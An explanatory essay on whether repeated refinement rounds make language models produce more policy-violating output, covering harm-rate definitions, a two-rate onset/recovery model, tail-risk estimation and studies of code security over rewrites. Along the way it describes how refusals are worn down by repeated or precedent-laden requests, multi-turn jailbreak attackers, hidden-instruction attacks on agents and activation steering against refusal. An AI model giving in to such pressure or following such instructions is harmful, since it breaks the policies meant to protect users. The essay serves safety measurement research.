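# Do more refinement rounds make language models produce more harmful output, and how should this be measured?

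## What a refinement loop is and why its effect on harm is unclear

A refinement loop sends the output of a language model (a program that writes text in answer to a prompt) back into a model, once or many times, with a request to improve it. Each pass is a round. The first draft is round 0, and all the texts produced for one task, including the first draft, form a chain. Developers run these loops on code, advertising copy, research ideas and the example answers used to train other models.

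Refinement loops are usually run to improve quality. In Self-Refine, a method from 2023, a model writes an answer, writes feedback on it and then rewrites it. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) cites absolute gains of 5 to 40% for Self-Refine across tasks. Rounds that improve quality could make harmful output more likely, make it less likely or have no effect on it. Here, an output is harmful if it breaks a stated content or conduct policy, such as a rule against misleading claims in advertisements or against instructions for making a weapon.

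### An announcement rewritten five times

Suppose a small firm wants a hundred-word announcement of a new desk lamp. A model acting as the generator gets the brief and writes round 0, which gives the lamp's name, price, launch date and battery life (twelve hours on the lowest setting). A critic, often the same model under a different prompt, comments that the opening is flat and the battery life comes too late. The generator uses the draft and the comments to write round 1, which puts the battery life in the first line. The loop repeats until a stopping rule is met. Here the rule is to stop after five rewrites, so the chain has six texts and the firm publishes the last.

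Rounds 2 to 5 run the same way. The critic finds the text wordy, and the generator shortens it. By round 3 "twelve hours on the lowest setting" may have become "twelve hours", and by round 5 "light that lasts all day", even though nobody asked for a false claim. The loop could also correct the text. If round 0 had left out the lowest setting, a critic with access to the brief might have put it back. The lamp is invented, but a real loop could go either way, and how often each outcome occurs presumably depends on how the developer set the loop up.

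### The choices that define a loop

A developer first has to decide whether the model that generates the text also criticises it or a second model does. Using one model is simpler, but it is likely to miss the same problems as a critic that it missed as a generator, and models tend to favour their own text when they compare answers.

What each round's prompt contains also matters. From the second turn on, Javaji and colleagues gave the model only its previous output and a short instruction to improve it, deliberately omitting the original task to stress the model's coherence. In such a loop, no critic could check the lamp's battery life, because the prompt no longer contains the brief. Other loops restate the task every round, and some keep the entire history of drafts and comments in the prompt.

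Keeping the full history preserves the brief, but the history can itself change what a model does. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) tested 13 models that run on a user's own device. Each had a policy to follow, and in one condition the history included a similar request that the model had correctly granted. That single precedent lowered the rate of safe behaviour in all 13 models. Qwen3.5-9B almost never broke the policy without the precedent but broke it in nearly a quarter of episodes with it. Nemotron-3.5 broke it in more than half of episodes with the precedent. These agents handled requests and had no drafts to revise, so the result only suggests that a refinement loop that keeps every earlier draft in view may behave differently from one that keeps only the last, even if all else is equal.

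Then there is the stopping rule. A loop can run for a fixed number of rounds, as the lamp's did and as the twelve-turn protocol of Javaji and colleagues did, or it can stop when a judge is satisfied. A judge is whatever person, model or program rates the outputs. Cayir, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Refine-n-Judge*, built a loop of the judged kind to produce training data. One model, such as Llama 3.3-70B, fills all the roles:

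1. It gets the question and the current answer and writes feedback.
2. It uses the feedback to write a new answer.
3. It grades the old and new answers on criteria such as accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and relevance, adds up the grades and picks a winner. The order of the two answers alternates, because models lean towards an answer for its position alone.
4. If the new answer wins, it becomes the current answer and the loop repeats, up to ten rounds. If the old answer wins, the loop stops and keeps it.

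Cayir and colleagues also ran the loop without the judge, so every rewrite was accepted. With only one or two rounds, GPT-4, acting as an outside judge, chose between the judged and unjudged versions about evenly. With more rounds, it chose the judged version in up to 72.5% of comparisons. Within the unjudged chains, later answers were usually worse and tended to be longer. Answer 5 beat answer 2 in only 33% of comparisons, and answer 9 beat answer 6 in only 40%. In the judged chains, answer 5 beat answer 2 in 81% of comparisons.

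The 81% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a new answer enters a judged chain only if the judge has already preferred it, which favors later answers. Few chains also get as far as answer 5; on a set of 78,000 questions, most stopped after one or two refinements. Cayir and colleagues tested the judge's consistency by showing it the same pairs again, ten times each in random order. It always confirmed its choice between answers 0 and 1, but its consistency fell to 80% within four refinements. Its choice between the last accepted answer and the one it had rejected was close to random, so the point at which such a loop stops is partly a matter of chance.

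None of the five criteria that Cayir and colleagues name is about harm, and they measured quality throughout. A rewrite that is clearer, more complete and more dangerous could therefore pass this judge. The experiment does show that unfiltered rounds can make text worse by the loop's own criteria, and it would be surprising if they never made it less safe.

### Four instructions a loop may carry

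The loop's instruction probably matters more than any of these mechanics. It can be vague ("improve it"), or it can tell the model to change a particular quality ("make it shorter"), raise a score, or remove harmful content.

Vague instructions don't specify what counts as better, and small changes in their wording can change the results. Javaji and colleagues compared "improve it", "make it better" and "refine it" on 50 hard mathematics problems. After twelve turns, Llama-3.1-8B answered about 34% correctly under "improve it", 44% under "make it better" and at most 16% under "refine it". A more specific instruction, to elaborate each step in more detail, brought it to about 82%. The exact figures call for some caution because a Gemini model graded all twelve turns of a run together and was shown the correct answer. But such large differences between near-synonyms make it hard to attribute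 a single effect to additional rounds, whether on quality or on harm.

Asking for a particular quality steers the text towards it, sometimes at the expense of another. When Javaji and colleagues asked for more novel research ideas, originality scores rose in the early turns and feasibility fell over time. Safety could decline in the same way. Asking for "more practical detail" in a text about household chemicals carries a fairly obvious risk of making it more harmful, unlike asking for brevity.

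A proxy score is a measurable stand-in for what the user wants, such as the predicted number of clicks on the lamp announcement. The critic may then be just a program that returns a number, and the loop keeps whatever raises it. Cayir and colleagues mention that adding friendliness or chattiness to the criteria could make their own loop aim at engagement, and they warn that work towards engagement can slide into manipulation. They did not test this. In the lamp announcement, "all day" may well attract more clicks than "twelve hours on the lowest setting", and the score would not penalize it for being less accurate.

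In a refinement loop designed to remove harm, the critic checks for policy violations and the generator rewrites the text to remove them. The loop can still miss a violation, introduce a new one during the rewrite, or remove content the user needed. A falling harm rate would suggest that this kind of loop is reducing harm, but it would be very weak evidence about a loop that optimizes for clicks.

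### Fresh answers and repeated requests

Two other procedures also produce many outputs from one task and are easy to confuse with refinement. The first is to give the model the same prompt repeatedly, say ten times, with no draft or feedback, and collect the separate answers. This is the natural comparison for a loop that produces ten texts. If the ten separate answers include a harmful one as often as the loop's ten texts do, any increase in risk over a single answer comes from producing more outputs, not from the feedback.

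Cayir and colleagues made this kind of comparison for quality. They had the model write ten fresh answers, picked the best with a separate prompt and compared it with the refined answer, which had taken 3.4 rounds on average. GPT-4 preferred the refined answer 98.4% of the time, though some of that margin may reflect GPT-4's own preferences. The advantage was much smaller on a task with a checkable result, finding an acronym for a title, where refined answers were right in 81.2% of cases and single fresh answers in 74.8%. The study did not count harmful outputs for either method.

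In the other procedure, a user keeps pressing a request that the model has refused. The user wants to change the refusal, and there may be no draft at all. *Correct Precedents* found that a refused request can succeed when the user sends it again word for word. If round 0 is a refusal and the loop replies "this can be better, improve it", the loop has in effect repeated the request, and a harmful text at round 3 may result from that repetition rather than from revision. An experiment therefore has to separate chains that begin with a refusal from chains that begin with a harmless draft.

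Pressure over many turns does not always wear a model down, either. *ADVERSA* (2026) set an automated attacker on versions of Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini in 15 conversations and scored each reply, with low scores for refusals and 5 for a full collapse. Two of the Claude conversations reached 5 in the first round. After round 2 the average score of all three models was flat or falling, and the conversations that had not collapsed early mostly settled into refusal by rounds 6 to 10. Fifteen conversations are very few, and the study tested an attacker rather than an editor refining a draft. Still, the pattern is evidence against the idea that every additional turn weakens a model's defences.

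### Why the question is open

There are good reasons to expect more harm with more rounds. Each round gives the model another chance to break the policy, and a loop that selects for a score will, given enough rounds, end up favoring exaggerations and omissions that raise it. Javaji and colleagues cite earlier work in which asking a model "Are you sure?" made its answers less accurate, so self-checking can't be relied on to prevent this.

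The case that refinement reduces harm is about as strong as the opposite case. A violation is often easier for a critic to spot in a finished text than for a writer to avoid while writing. Cayir and colleagues gave their loop deliberately wrong answers, such as the claim that a swallowed watermelon seed will grow in the stomach, and GPT-4's truthfulness scores rose by 92% after refinement. If loops can correct falsehoods, they may also be able to correct policy violations.

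These two arguments are compatible. One loop can spoil some harmless drafts and repair some harmful ones, so the net effect depends on how often each happens, which has to be measured. Existing measurements mostly cover older or smaller models and count something other than policy violations. Javaji and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B for qualities such as correctness and originality. No one seems to have published a study of 2026 frontier models (the most capable ones available) that counts violations round by round and compares them with fresh answers, although the literature is so large that one could easily have gone unnoticed. *ADVERSA* comes closest, but it studied attacks rather than revision.

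Developers' safety reports, known as system cards, contain a good deal on long conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 summarizes single-turn and multi-turn results separately. Compared with Claude Opus 5, the new model did slightly worse on single harmful requests, mainly those about illegal substances. In multi-turn tests, it did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. These results compare two models over whole conversations, so they don't show whether violations tend to come early or late.

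OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the share of all the model's messages that comply with policy in conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, counting opening and final replies together. For coding work inside the company, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks, kept the earlier conversation unchanged and had the model generate one new final turn for each. A monitor flagged 34 of these turns (0.063%) as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 for the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither figure separates early turns from late ones or first drafts from revisions.

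OpenAI reports results by number of attempts. In its test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, attackers adapt over several turns, and the model passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. In a test of malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, the estimated rate of successful attack over 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The chance of at least one failure can only stay level or rise as attempts accumulate, even if later attempts are no riskier than the first, so results of this kind are not evidence that later attempts are more dangerous.

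## What a harm rate by round can mean, and what chance alone predicts

The chance of at least one failure is one of several numbers that could be called a loop's harm rate, and the others can fall as well as rise.

### Three rates from one set of chains

If "twelve hours on the lowest setting" in the lamp announcement becomes "all day" in round 2, stays that way in round 3 and is corrected in round 4, each measure counts the chain differently. The rate at round *k* is the share of chains whose text at that round is harmful, so this chain adds to the rate only at rounds 2 and 3. The cumulative risk is the share of chains with at least one harmful text so far, so this chain adds to it from round 2 onwards, even after the correction. The delivered rate is the share of chains whose delivered text is harmful. This chain adds nothing to that rate if the firm publishes the round 5 text. If the firm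 instead publishes the version with the most predicted clicks, it may well publish the harmful text from round 3.

When every chain runs for the same number of rounds and the firm publishes the last text, the delivered rate is the harm rate at the last round. The two rates can differ in other loops. For example, the judged loop of Cayir and colleagues stops each chain at a different point and keeps the last answer its judge accepted. The delivered answers therefore come from different rounds, and their harm rate need not match the rate in any single round.

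The gap between these numbers can be large, as Jamil and Schmitt (2026) show in *TAF-MED*, although they studied conversations, not revision. They put eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.3, through 500 fixed three-turn conversations. In each, a user with a serious illness announces a plan to treat it without a doctor and keeps asking for advice on medicines. They counted a reply as unsafe if it helped with the plan, for example by confirming a drug or giving a dose. GPT-4o labelled the replies and agreed with physicians on 94.3% of a checked sample.

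The unsafe rate was 26.4% at the first turn, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third, while the cumulative risk, the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply, was 71.6%. Of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe reply at the second turn, 495 had a safe one at the third. Jamil and Schmitt count those 495 as failures, which is reasonable because the user already has the unsafe advice. In a refinement loop, the user may never see the drafts, so the cumulative risk matters mainly when drafts have effects of their own, such as when an agent runs each version of its code or when other people or programs read the drafts in logs.

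### Which text counts

A round can produce comments from the critic as well as a draft, and a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers) also produces a reasoning trace. A study that judges only final answers can report a different harm rate from one that judges all of this text.

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, measured this difference for single answers. They gave 15 reasoning models about 41,000 prompts each from public collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3 scored the reasoning and the answer separately, from 1 to 5, on twenty principles such as physical harm, privacy and misinformation. Li and colleagues averaged the two judges' scores and treated a text as harmful if the average reached 4 on any principle. They call a case "unsafe" if both reasoning and answer are harmful, a "leak" if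 only the reasoning is harmful, and an "escape" if only the answer is. In one leak, the model refused a request about poisoning someone after going through possible methods in its reasoning. In one escape, the model's reasoning about a request for video game recipes looked harmless, but its answer gave instructions for real weapons.

Both mismatches were rare. Leaks made up 0.49% of cases for Gemini Pro 3.1, 0.08% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.05% for DeepMath-Zero-7B, the highest of the 15 models. Average severity was higher in the reasoning than in the answer for every model, but always by less than 0.03 points on the five-point scale. In six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, escapes outnumbered leaks, so judging only the reasoning would miss more harmful cases than judging only the answers. Both judges were also among the models tested, which is a weakness, but they agreed with human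 raters on 80 samples at least as well as the raters agreed with each other.

A small leak rate per round can still matter over many rounds. If leaks occurred in 0.49% of rounds, up to nearly 5% of ten-round chains could contain one. The prompts here were chosen to provoke harm, so ordinary editing tasks should produce it much less often. A more basic problem is that rounds may contain different numbers of texts. Round 0 often has only a draft, while each later round adds a critique. A study that judges every text would therefore have more chances to find harm in later rounds, even if the drafts were equally safe throughout. A fair comparison counts the same kinds of text at every round.

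### A model with two rates

A simple model shows how a harm rate can change over rounds even when the loop itself stays the same. Let *a* be the onset rate, the chance that a harmless text becomes harmful in the next round, and *b* the recovery rate, the chance that a harmful text becomes harmless in the next round. Suppose both are the same in every round and for every chain. Let p(k) be the harm rate at round *k*.

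A text can be harmful at round *k* + 1 in two ways. Either it was harmful already and the rewrite did not repair it, which has probability p(k)(1 − b), or it was harmless and the rewrite spoiled it, which has probability (1 − p(k))a. Adding them gives

p(k+1) = p(k)(1 − b) + (1 − p(k))a.

The rate stops moving when the chains that turn harmful in a round balance those that recover, that is, when (1 − p)a = pb. Solving for *p* gives a/(a + b). Each round multiplies the distance from that level by (1 − a − b), so

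p(k) = a/(a + b) + [p(0) − a/(a + b)](1 − a − b)^k.

The cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − p(0))(1 − a)^k. It does not depend on the recovery rate, because a harmful output still counts after a later round repairs it.

Suppose *a* is 1% and *b* is 20%. The settling level is 1/21, or about 4.8%, and each round closes 21% of the remaining distance to it.

| Round | Rate if every first draft is harmless | Rate if 10% of first drafts are harmful | Rate if every first draft is harmful | Cumulative risk if every first draft is harmless |
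|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 8.9% | 80.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 8.0% | 64.2% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 6.4% | 34.1% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 4.3% | 5.3% | 13.8% | 9.6% |

The same loop can therefore raise or lower the harm rate, depending on the rate among the drafts it starts with. A team would correctly find that refinement introduces harm if it tested the loop on clean advertising briefs, and that refinement removes harm if it used toxic drafts instead. In the 10% column, the harm rate falls by almost half, while the cumulative risk, which the column doesn't show, rises from 10% to 18.6%.

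The delivered rate also depends on how the loop selects its output. Starting from harmless drafts, a loop that always publishes round 10 delivers harmful text 4.3% of the time. A loop that chose among all eleven texts would deliver no harmful text if it always picked a harmless one. If it picked the text with the highest score, and a harmful version scored highest whenever there was one, it would deliver harmful text in 9.6% of chains.

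In all of these cases the onset rate is a constant 1%, so a rising harm rate is not evidence that later rounds are more dangerous than earlier ones. Later rounds would be more dangerous only if *a* rose with the number of rounds or *b* fell. An experiment can detect either change only if it records whether each text was harmful before the rewrite as well as after.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same recursion for right and wrong answers. They assumed that a model keeps a right answer with a fixed probability (here 1 − *a*) and corrects a wrong one with another (here *b*), so accuracy settles at *b*/(*a* + *b*). They tested this on eight models, from Llama3-8B to GPT-4 Turbo, and eight sets of questions. They estimated both probabilities from a single round of correction and used them to predict accuracy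 over five rounds. The predictions were close to the observed accuracy. When they varied the starting accuracy, the final accuracy converged to the same level, as the formula implies.

This is decent support for the two-state model on questions with a right answer, though all eight language models tested are old and none of the tests concerned harm. The derivation also assumes that the chance of a flip depends only on the current answer. That could hold in Yang and colleagues' loop because they gave the language model only its latest answer. If a loop keeps the whole history in the prompt, the chance may also depend on earlier answers. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) cites separate work by Liu and Meng that also uses a two-state model of repeated revision, including on proprietary systems, but the paper treats the dependence of the two rates on the operation and its inputs as an open empirical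 question.

The medical conversations clearly fail the constancy test. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 53.7% had an unsafe one at the second turn. Of the 1,350 that were still safe after the second turn, 16.6% had an unsafe reply at the third. A constant rate was unlikely because the user asked different questions at each turn. The rate may be steadier in a refinement loop that repeats one instruction.

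### Counting flips in both directions

Estimating *a* and *b* requires following individual answers through a revision. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, did this for 29 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) over one round. The tasks were yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), school arithmetic (GSM8K) and judging whether correlations support a causal claim (Corr2Cause). Each model saw the question, its previous answer and an instruction to reconsider, but no new evidence.

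Zhang calls a change from right to wrong a harmful flip and a change from wrong to right a helpful flip. "Harmful" here means only that the answer got worse. The harm rate in this sense is the share of initially right answers that the revision spoils, and the recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that it repairs. They correspond to *a* and *b*, with "wrong" in place of "harmful output". The change in accuracy is then

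(1 − starting accuracy) × recovery rate − starting accuracy × harm rate.

Two of the results show why starting accuracy matters so much. On the arithmetic questions, Llama-3.1-8B began with 230 right answers out of 1,319. Revision spoiled 44 of the 230 (19.1%) and repaired 381 of the 1,089 wrong ones (35.0%), so accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points. On the yes/no questions, Llama-3.1-70B began with 2,921 right answers out of 3,270. Revision spoiled 159 of the 2,921 (5.4%) and repaired 122 of the 349 wrong ones (35.0%), so accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The larger model repaired wrong answers at the same rate and spoiled right ones at a much lower rate, but it lost accuracy because it had so many right answers to spoil and so few wrong ones to repair.

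The break-even point is the accuracy at which the two-rate model settles. At its observed rates, Llama-3.1-70B would have gained from revision if it had started below about 87% accuracy, but it started at 89%. At the smaller model's rates, revision would have lowered any starting accuracy above about 65%. The two models faced different tasks, so these figures are weak evidence about which is better at revising in general.

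For harmful content, the effect is likely to be stronger, since a good current model rarely writes a harmful first draft for an ordinary request. Suppose 1% of first drafts are harmful, and revision makes 40% of those harmless and 0.5% of the rest harmful. The harm rate then falls by 0.4 percentage points and rises by 0.495, a slight net increase, even though a harmful draft is eighty times more likely to become harmless than a harmless one is to become harmful. The same revision step will therefore look worse as first drafts get safer.

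In Zhang's experiments, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on the yes/no questions, 10 of 28 on arithmetic and 9 of 26 on causal claims. Eleven models also revised the yes/no answers under five instructions, with the first answers held fixed. Average accuracy fell under all five, but least under a neutral request to double-check. Stronger encouragement to switch answers added more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

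Quite different behaviour can produce similarly small net changes. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 right answers to 1,216 on arithmetic because 27 wrong answers became right and 31 right answers became wrong. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers before and after, with no changes in either direction, because its procedure kept the old answer unless the model's output explicitly called for a change. If a study reports only the harm rate before and after revision, readers can't tell whether the loop left every text alone or made equal numbers of texts harmful and harmless.

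Zhang tested no commercial frontier models and could check the full paired records for only two settings, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain. One round also cannot show whether the rates stay constant. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instruct-of-Reflection*, followed answers over several rounds, though with older models, mainly GPT-3.5. On two sets of arithmetic problems, right answers that became wrong often equalled or outnumbered wrong answers that were corrected, and accuracy fluctuated or fell. When Liu and colleagues counted only the corrections, accuracy appeared to climb steadily. Cumulative risk has the opposite bias, because it counts every onset and no recovery.

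Better checking might reduce harmful flips, but a model that checks its own work may fix some errors while introducing others. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) compared rules under which any, most or all of several self-checks had to flag an answer before the model revised it. Looser rules flagged more answers, so they caught more wrong ones but also exposed more right ones to revision. Under all three rules, revision broke a larger share of the right answers than it fixed of the wrong ones. A stricter safety critic in a refinement loop could plausibly raise both *b* and *a* in the same way, because it would send more harmless drafts back for rewriting.

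### What repetition does by itself

If a model has a fixed chance *p* of answering a prompt harmfully, and someone asks *k* times from scratch, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When *p* is 1%, that chance is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models on 313 plainly harmful requests, with no jailbreak. They used another model to score each answer and counted scores of at least 0.75 out of 1 as harmful. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of requests when sampled once per request, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when sampled 10,000 times. The share rose from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4 and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

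Not all of that increase is due to repetition. The single answer came from greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next word or word fragment. The 10,000 came from random sampling, which can produce texts that greedy decoding never would. The judge's errors also accumulate over many answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests whose 10,000 answers were all harmless. Even so, a model that passes a test with one answer per prompt can fail on many of the same prompts if people keep asking.

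Ten thousand samples per prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues devised a cheaper way to estimate rare probabilities. It uses importance sampling, which means drawing samples from a source where the rare event is common and then correcting for the difference. The method has four steps:

1. Make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that pushes it away from refusing.
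2. Keep this version close to the original, for instance by blending the two models' word probabilities or by handing back to the original after the first few words. A small set of prompts serves to choose the settings.
3. Draw answers from the unsafe version and have the judge mark each one as harmful or not.
4. Give each harmful answer a weight, its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version that produced it. Add up the weights and divide by the number of all answers drawn.

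Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each is a thousand times less probable under the original model. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 0.001, so the weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimated risk of 1 in 10,000. Plain sampling would need tens of thousands of answers to estimate a risk this small. In the tests, the method matched large-scale sampling with one-tenth to one-twentieth as many answers.

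The method needs access to the model's internals, so outside researchers can't use it on most commercial models. Angell and colleagues tried it only on single answers from models without extended reasoning. They sketch a multi-turn version whose weight is the product of one ratio per turn. That product would probably vary widely over ten rounds, and nobody seems to have tested this version on a refinement loop.

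Their results on paraphrases may matter more for such loops. They had Grok-3 reword each request in 25 harmless ways and found that this could change the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the risk rose from about one in a million to 19% under the most dangerous wording. Each round of a refinement loop gives the model a somewhat different text, so the risk could change sharply between rounds for reasons unrelated to the number of rounds.

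A model can also behave safely throughout a small test and still give dangerous answers once it handles billions of requests, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They found that the highest risks among tested prompts grow predictably with the number of prompts, which let them forecast failures at up to a thousand times the volume they had tested. A loop produces several texts per task instead of one, so it reaches those volumes after fewer tasks.

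### Why first failures can come early

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k assumes that every prompt carries the same risk, but the Llama-3.1-8B results indicate that some prompts are far riskier than others. If every request had a 1.6% chance of a harmful answer on each attempt, a few hundred attempts would have produced one for nearly every request. Yet 26% of requests still had none after 10,000 attempts.

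When some prompts are riskier than others, the rate of first failure can fall from round to round even if no prompt's risk changes, and this is easy to mistake for an effect of rounds. Suppose that, of 100 prompts, 50 never fail and the other 50 each have a 20% chance of failing in every round. On average, 10 prompts fail in the first round, so the rate of first failure is 10%. That leaves 90 prompts without a failure, of which 40 are risky. Eight of those fail in the second round, which is 8.9% of 90. In the third round, 6.4 of the remaining 82 fail, or 7.8%. By the tenth round, the rate is down to about 2.4%.

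These pooled figures fall because the risky prompts drop out of the count as they fail, leaving a safer group behind. The share of all prompts that fail in a given round, including those that have failed before, stays at 10% throughout. A study can therefore avoid mistaking this decline for an improvement in the model by continuing to run chains after they fail.

Over more than one attempt, prompts with unequal risks always have a lower cumulative risk than prompts with equal risks and the same average. In this example the cumulative risk reaches 44.6% after ten rounds, whereas it would reach 65.1% if every prompt had a 10% risk. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), which studies repeated attempts at solving problems, gives the general formula as 1 minus the average of (1 − p)^k over all prompts, where p is a prompt's risk per attempt and k is the number of attempts. How quickly the share of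 prompts that have not yet produced harmful output shrinks depends on how many have a risk close to zero. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that this share shrinks exponentially when all risks are equal. If the risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it shrinks only as 1/(k + 1), so about 9% of prompts would still have produced no harmful output after ten attempts, and 1% after a hundred.

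Early failures in real data are therefore hard to interpret. Three of the four failures in the small *ADVERSA* study came in the first round, but a few very risky cases among many safe ones would produce the same pattern. The drop from 53.7% to 16.6% in the medical conversations may have a similar cause, since the results pool eight very different models. Among conversations that started safely, the share that later turned unsafe ranged from 24.4% for Grok 4.3 to 96.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the third turn, most conversations with the models most likely to fail had already failed and were no longer counted.

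Differences in risk between prompts can also hide a real increase. Suppose half the prompts are again completely safe, but the pooled rate of first failure stays at 10% for three rounds. The risk for the other half must then have risen from 20% to 22.5% and then to 26.1%. Statistical models that give each prompt its own risk can distinguish changes in risk across rounds from differences between prompts, provided the experiment runs several chains from the same prompt.

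## Experiments on code that is rewritten again and again

Insecure code can do serious damage, but writing it seldom breaks a content policy. For example, a request for a login page is legitimate, and answering it with a page that has a weak password check is poor work but not a policy violation. Still, the most detailed round-by-round data come from code, partly because software can search many programs for known weaknesses with little effort. In these experiments, a flaw is a security weakness that a scanning tool, a test or a reviewer has identified. Because such flaws seldom violate a policy, a rise in them is only indirect evidence about policy violations.

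### Ten secure programs and forty chains

In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) began with ten C and Java programs that had no known flaws. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, rewrote each program ten times in a row under each of four instructions, one of which asked for more features and another for better security. This produced 400 rewritten programs in 40 chains. The researchers counted flaws using manual review and static analysis, in which a tool searches code for known weak patterns without running it.

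The average program had 2.1 flaws in the early rounds, 4.7 in the middle rounds and 6.2 in the late rounds. The feature instruction produced 158 flaws in total and the security instruction 38. Each total covers 100 programs, which gives 1.6 and 0.4 flaws per program, both below the early-round average. The figures would fit together better if the totals count newly introduced flaws and the averages count all flaws present.

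The best-known result is a 37.6% increase in critical flaws after five rounds, which Shukla and colleagues give in their abstract without a calculation. The figure is hard to interpret because the programs started with no flaws, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The baseline must be a later point, perhaps round 1, and a different baseline would give a different percentage. The averages don't show which baseline was used, because they cover flaws of every severity.

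A program that starts without flaws also has a count that can only rise at first. Suppose each round adds 1.2 flaws on average and repairs 15% of the existing ones, and neither rate changes. The program will then average 2.2 flaws over rounds 1 to 3, 4.7 over rounds 4 to 7 and 6.1 over rounds 8 to 10, and will eventually level off at eight. Those averages are very close to the reported ones. Two adjustable numbers can fit three averages fairly easily, so the match doesn't prove that the rates were constant. But it does show that, as in the two-rate model, the count can rise like this even if later rounds are no more dangerous than earlier ones.

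Under the security instruction, 27% of rounds improved the code, which was possible only when an earlier round had made it worse.

The statistical test has a different problem. Shukla and colleagues used an analysis of variance, which compares the spread between rounds with the spread within them. Their result has 9 and 90 degrees of freedom, which fits ten rounds with ten independent observations each. But the observations were not independent, because the program at round 6 contains most of the program at round 5, including its flaws. An analysis that followed the same ten programs through all ten rounds would have 9 and 81 degrees of freedom. Ignoring the dependence can make an effect look stronger or weaker than it is. The sums of squares in the same analysis also imply that round number accounts for about 59% of the variation in flaws, but the paper reports 42%.

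Each combination of program and instruction ran only once, so individual results depend a good deal on chance. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), coding agents did the same task three times from the same starting files and under the same conditions. For 123 of 560 combinations of flaw and set-up (22.0%), the flaw appeared in some of the three runs but not others. A difference between two single chains therefore means little. The rise in the average over forty chains is probably too large to be luck, but the experiment can't show whether it comes from the rounds themselves, the clean start or the growth of the programs.

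### What happens when the first draft is already flawed

*Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) adapted the experiment to code that starts out imperfect. It used Terraform files, which describe a company's cloud servers, storage and access rights. Gemini 2.0 Flash or Mistral Large, both older models, wrote a file for each of 458 tasks. A program called Checkov then tested the file against a list of security rules, and the model received the failures and tried again, up to five times.

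Security improved for most of the loop. The average share of checks passed rose from 73.2% for first drafts to 74.7%, 81.7%, 83.1% and 83.4% over the next four rounds, then fell to 82.6% at round 5. The flawed start explains part of the contrast with Shukla and colleagues, but the feedback in this loop also identified exactly which checks had failed, and the effects of these two differences can't be separated.

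The drop at the end may not be a real decline. Each chain stopped as soon as its code passed everything, so the easy cases left early. The number of checkable files fell from 2,649 at round 0 to 1,029 at round 5. The remaining files were harder, so their average would likely be lower even if no file got worse.

Despite the improvement, Agyekum and Santos also found that in 24.8% of individual steps, at least one check that had passed before the rewrite failed after it. This count includes ambiguous cases, because one check can apply to several items in the same file. If there are two storage areas and one loses its encryption, the same check both passes and fails. Under a stricter count, which requires the check to pass everywhere before the rewrite and fail everywhere after it, the figure is 5.2%. The strict count misses partial damage, so the true figure presumably lies between the two.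 On the broad count, 36.6% of broken checks passed again later, mostly in the next round.

These figures come closer than most to an onset rate for each round. The share of steps with breakage rose from 22.8% in the first round to 26.6% in the second and 29.5% in the third, then fell to 20.8% by the fifth. The figures are limited because the set of files changed from round to round and each configuration ran once, but they do not support the idea that later rewrites break more than early ones.

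The size of an edit predicted breakage much better than the round number did. Steps with breakage changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for steps without it. In most cases of breakage, the model had added, removed or renamed whole blocks and lost a security setting while doing so.

### Longer programs have room for more flaws

Programs tend to grow when a model keeps improving them, especially if the model is told to add features. If a program grows from 200 to 600 lines and every line is as safe as before, the expected number of flaws triples. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, reports 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines when the agent writes almost all the code. At that rate, about 9% of 200-line programs and 25% of 600-line programs would contain at least one flaw. A study that counted insecure programs would therefore find a steep rise, even though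 the code was no less safe per line.

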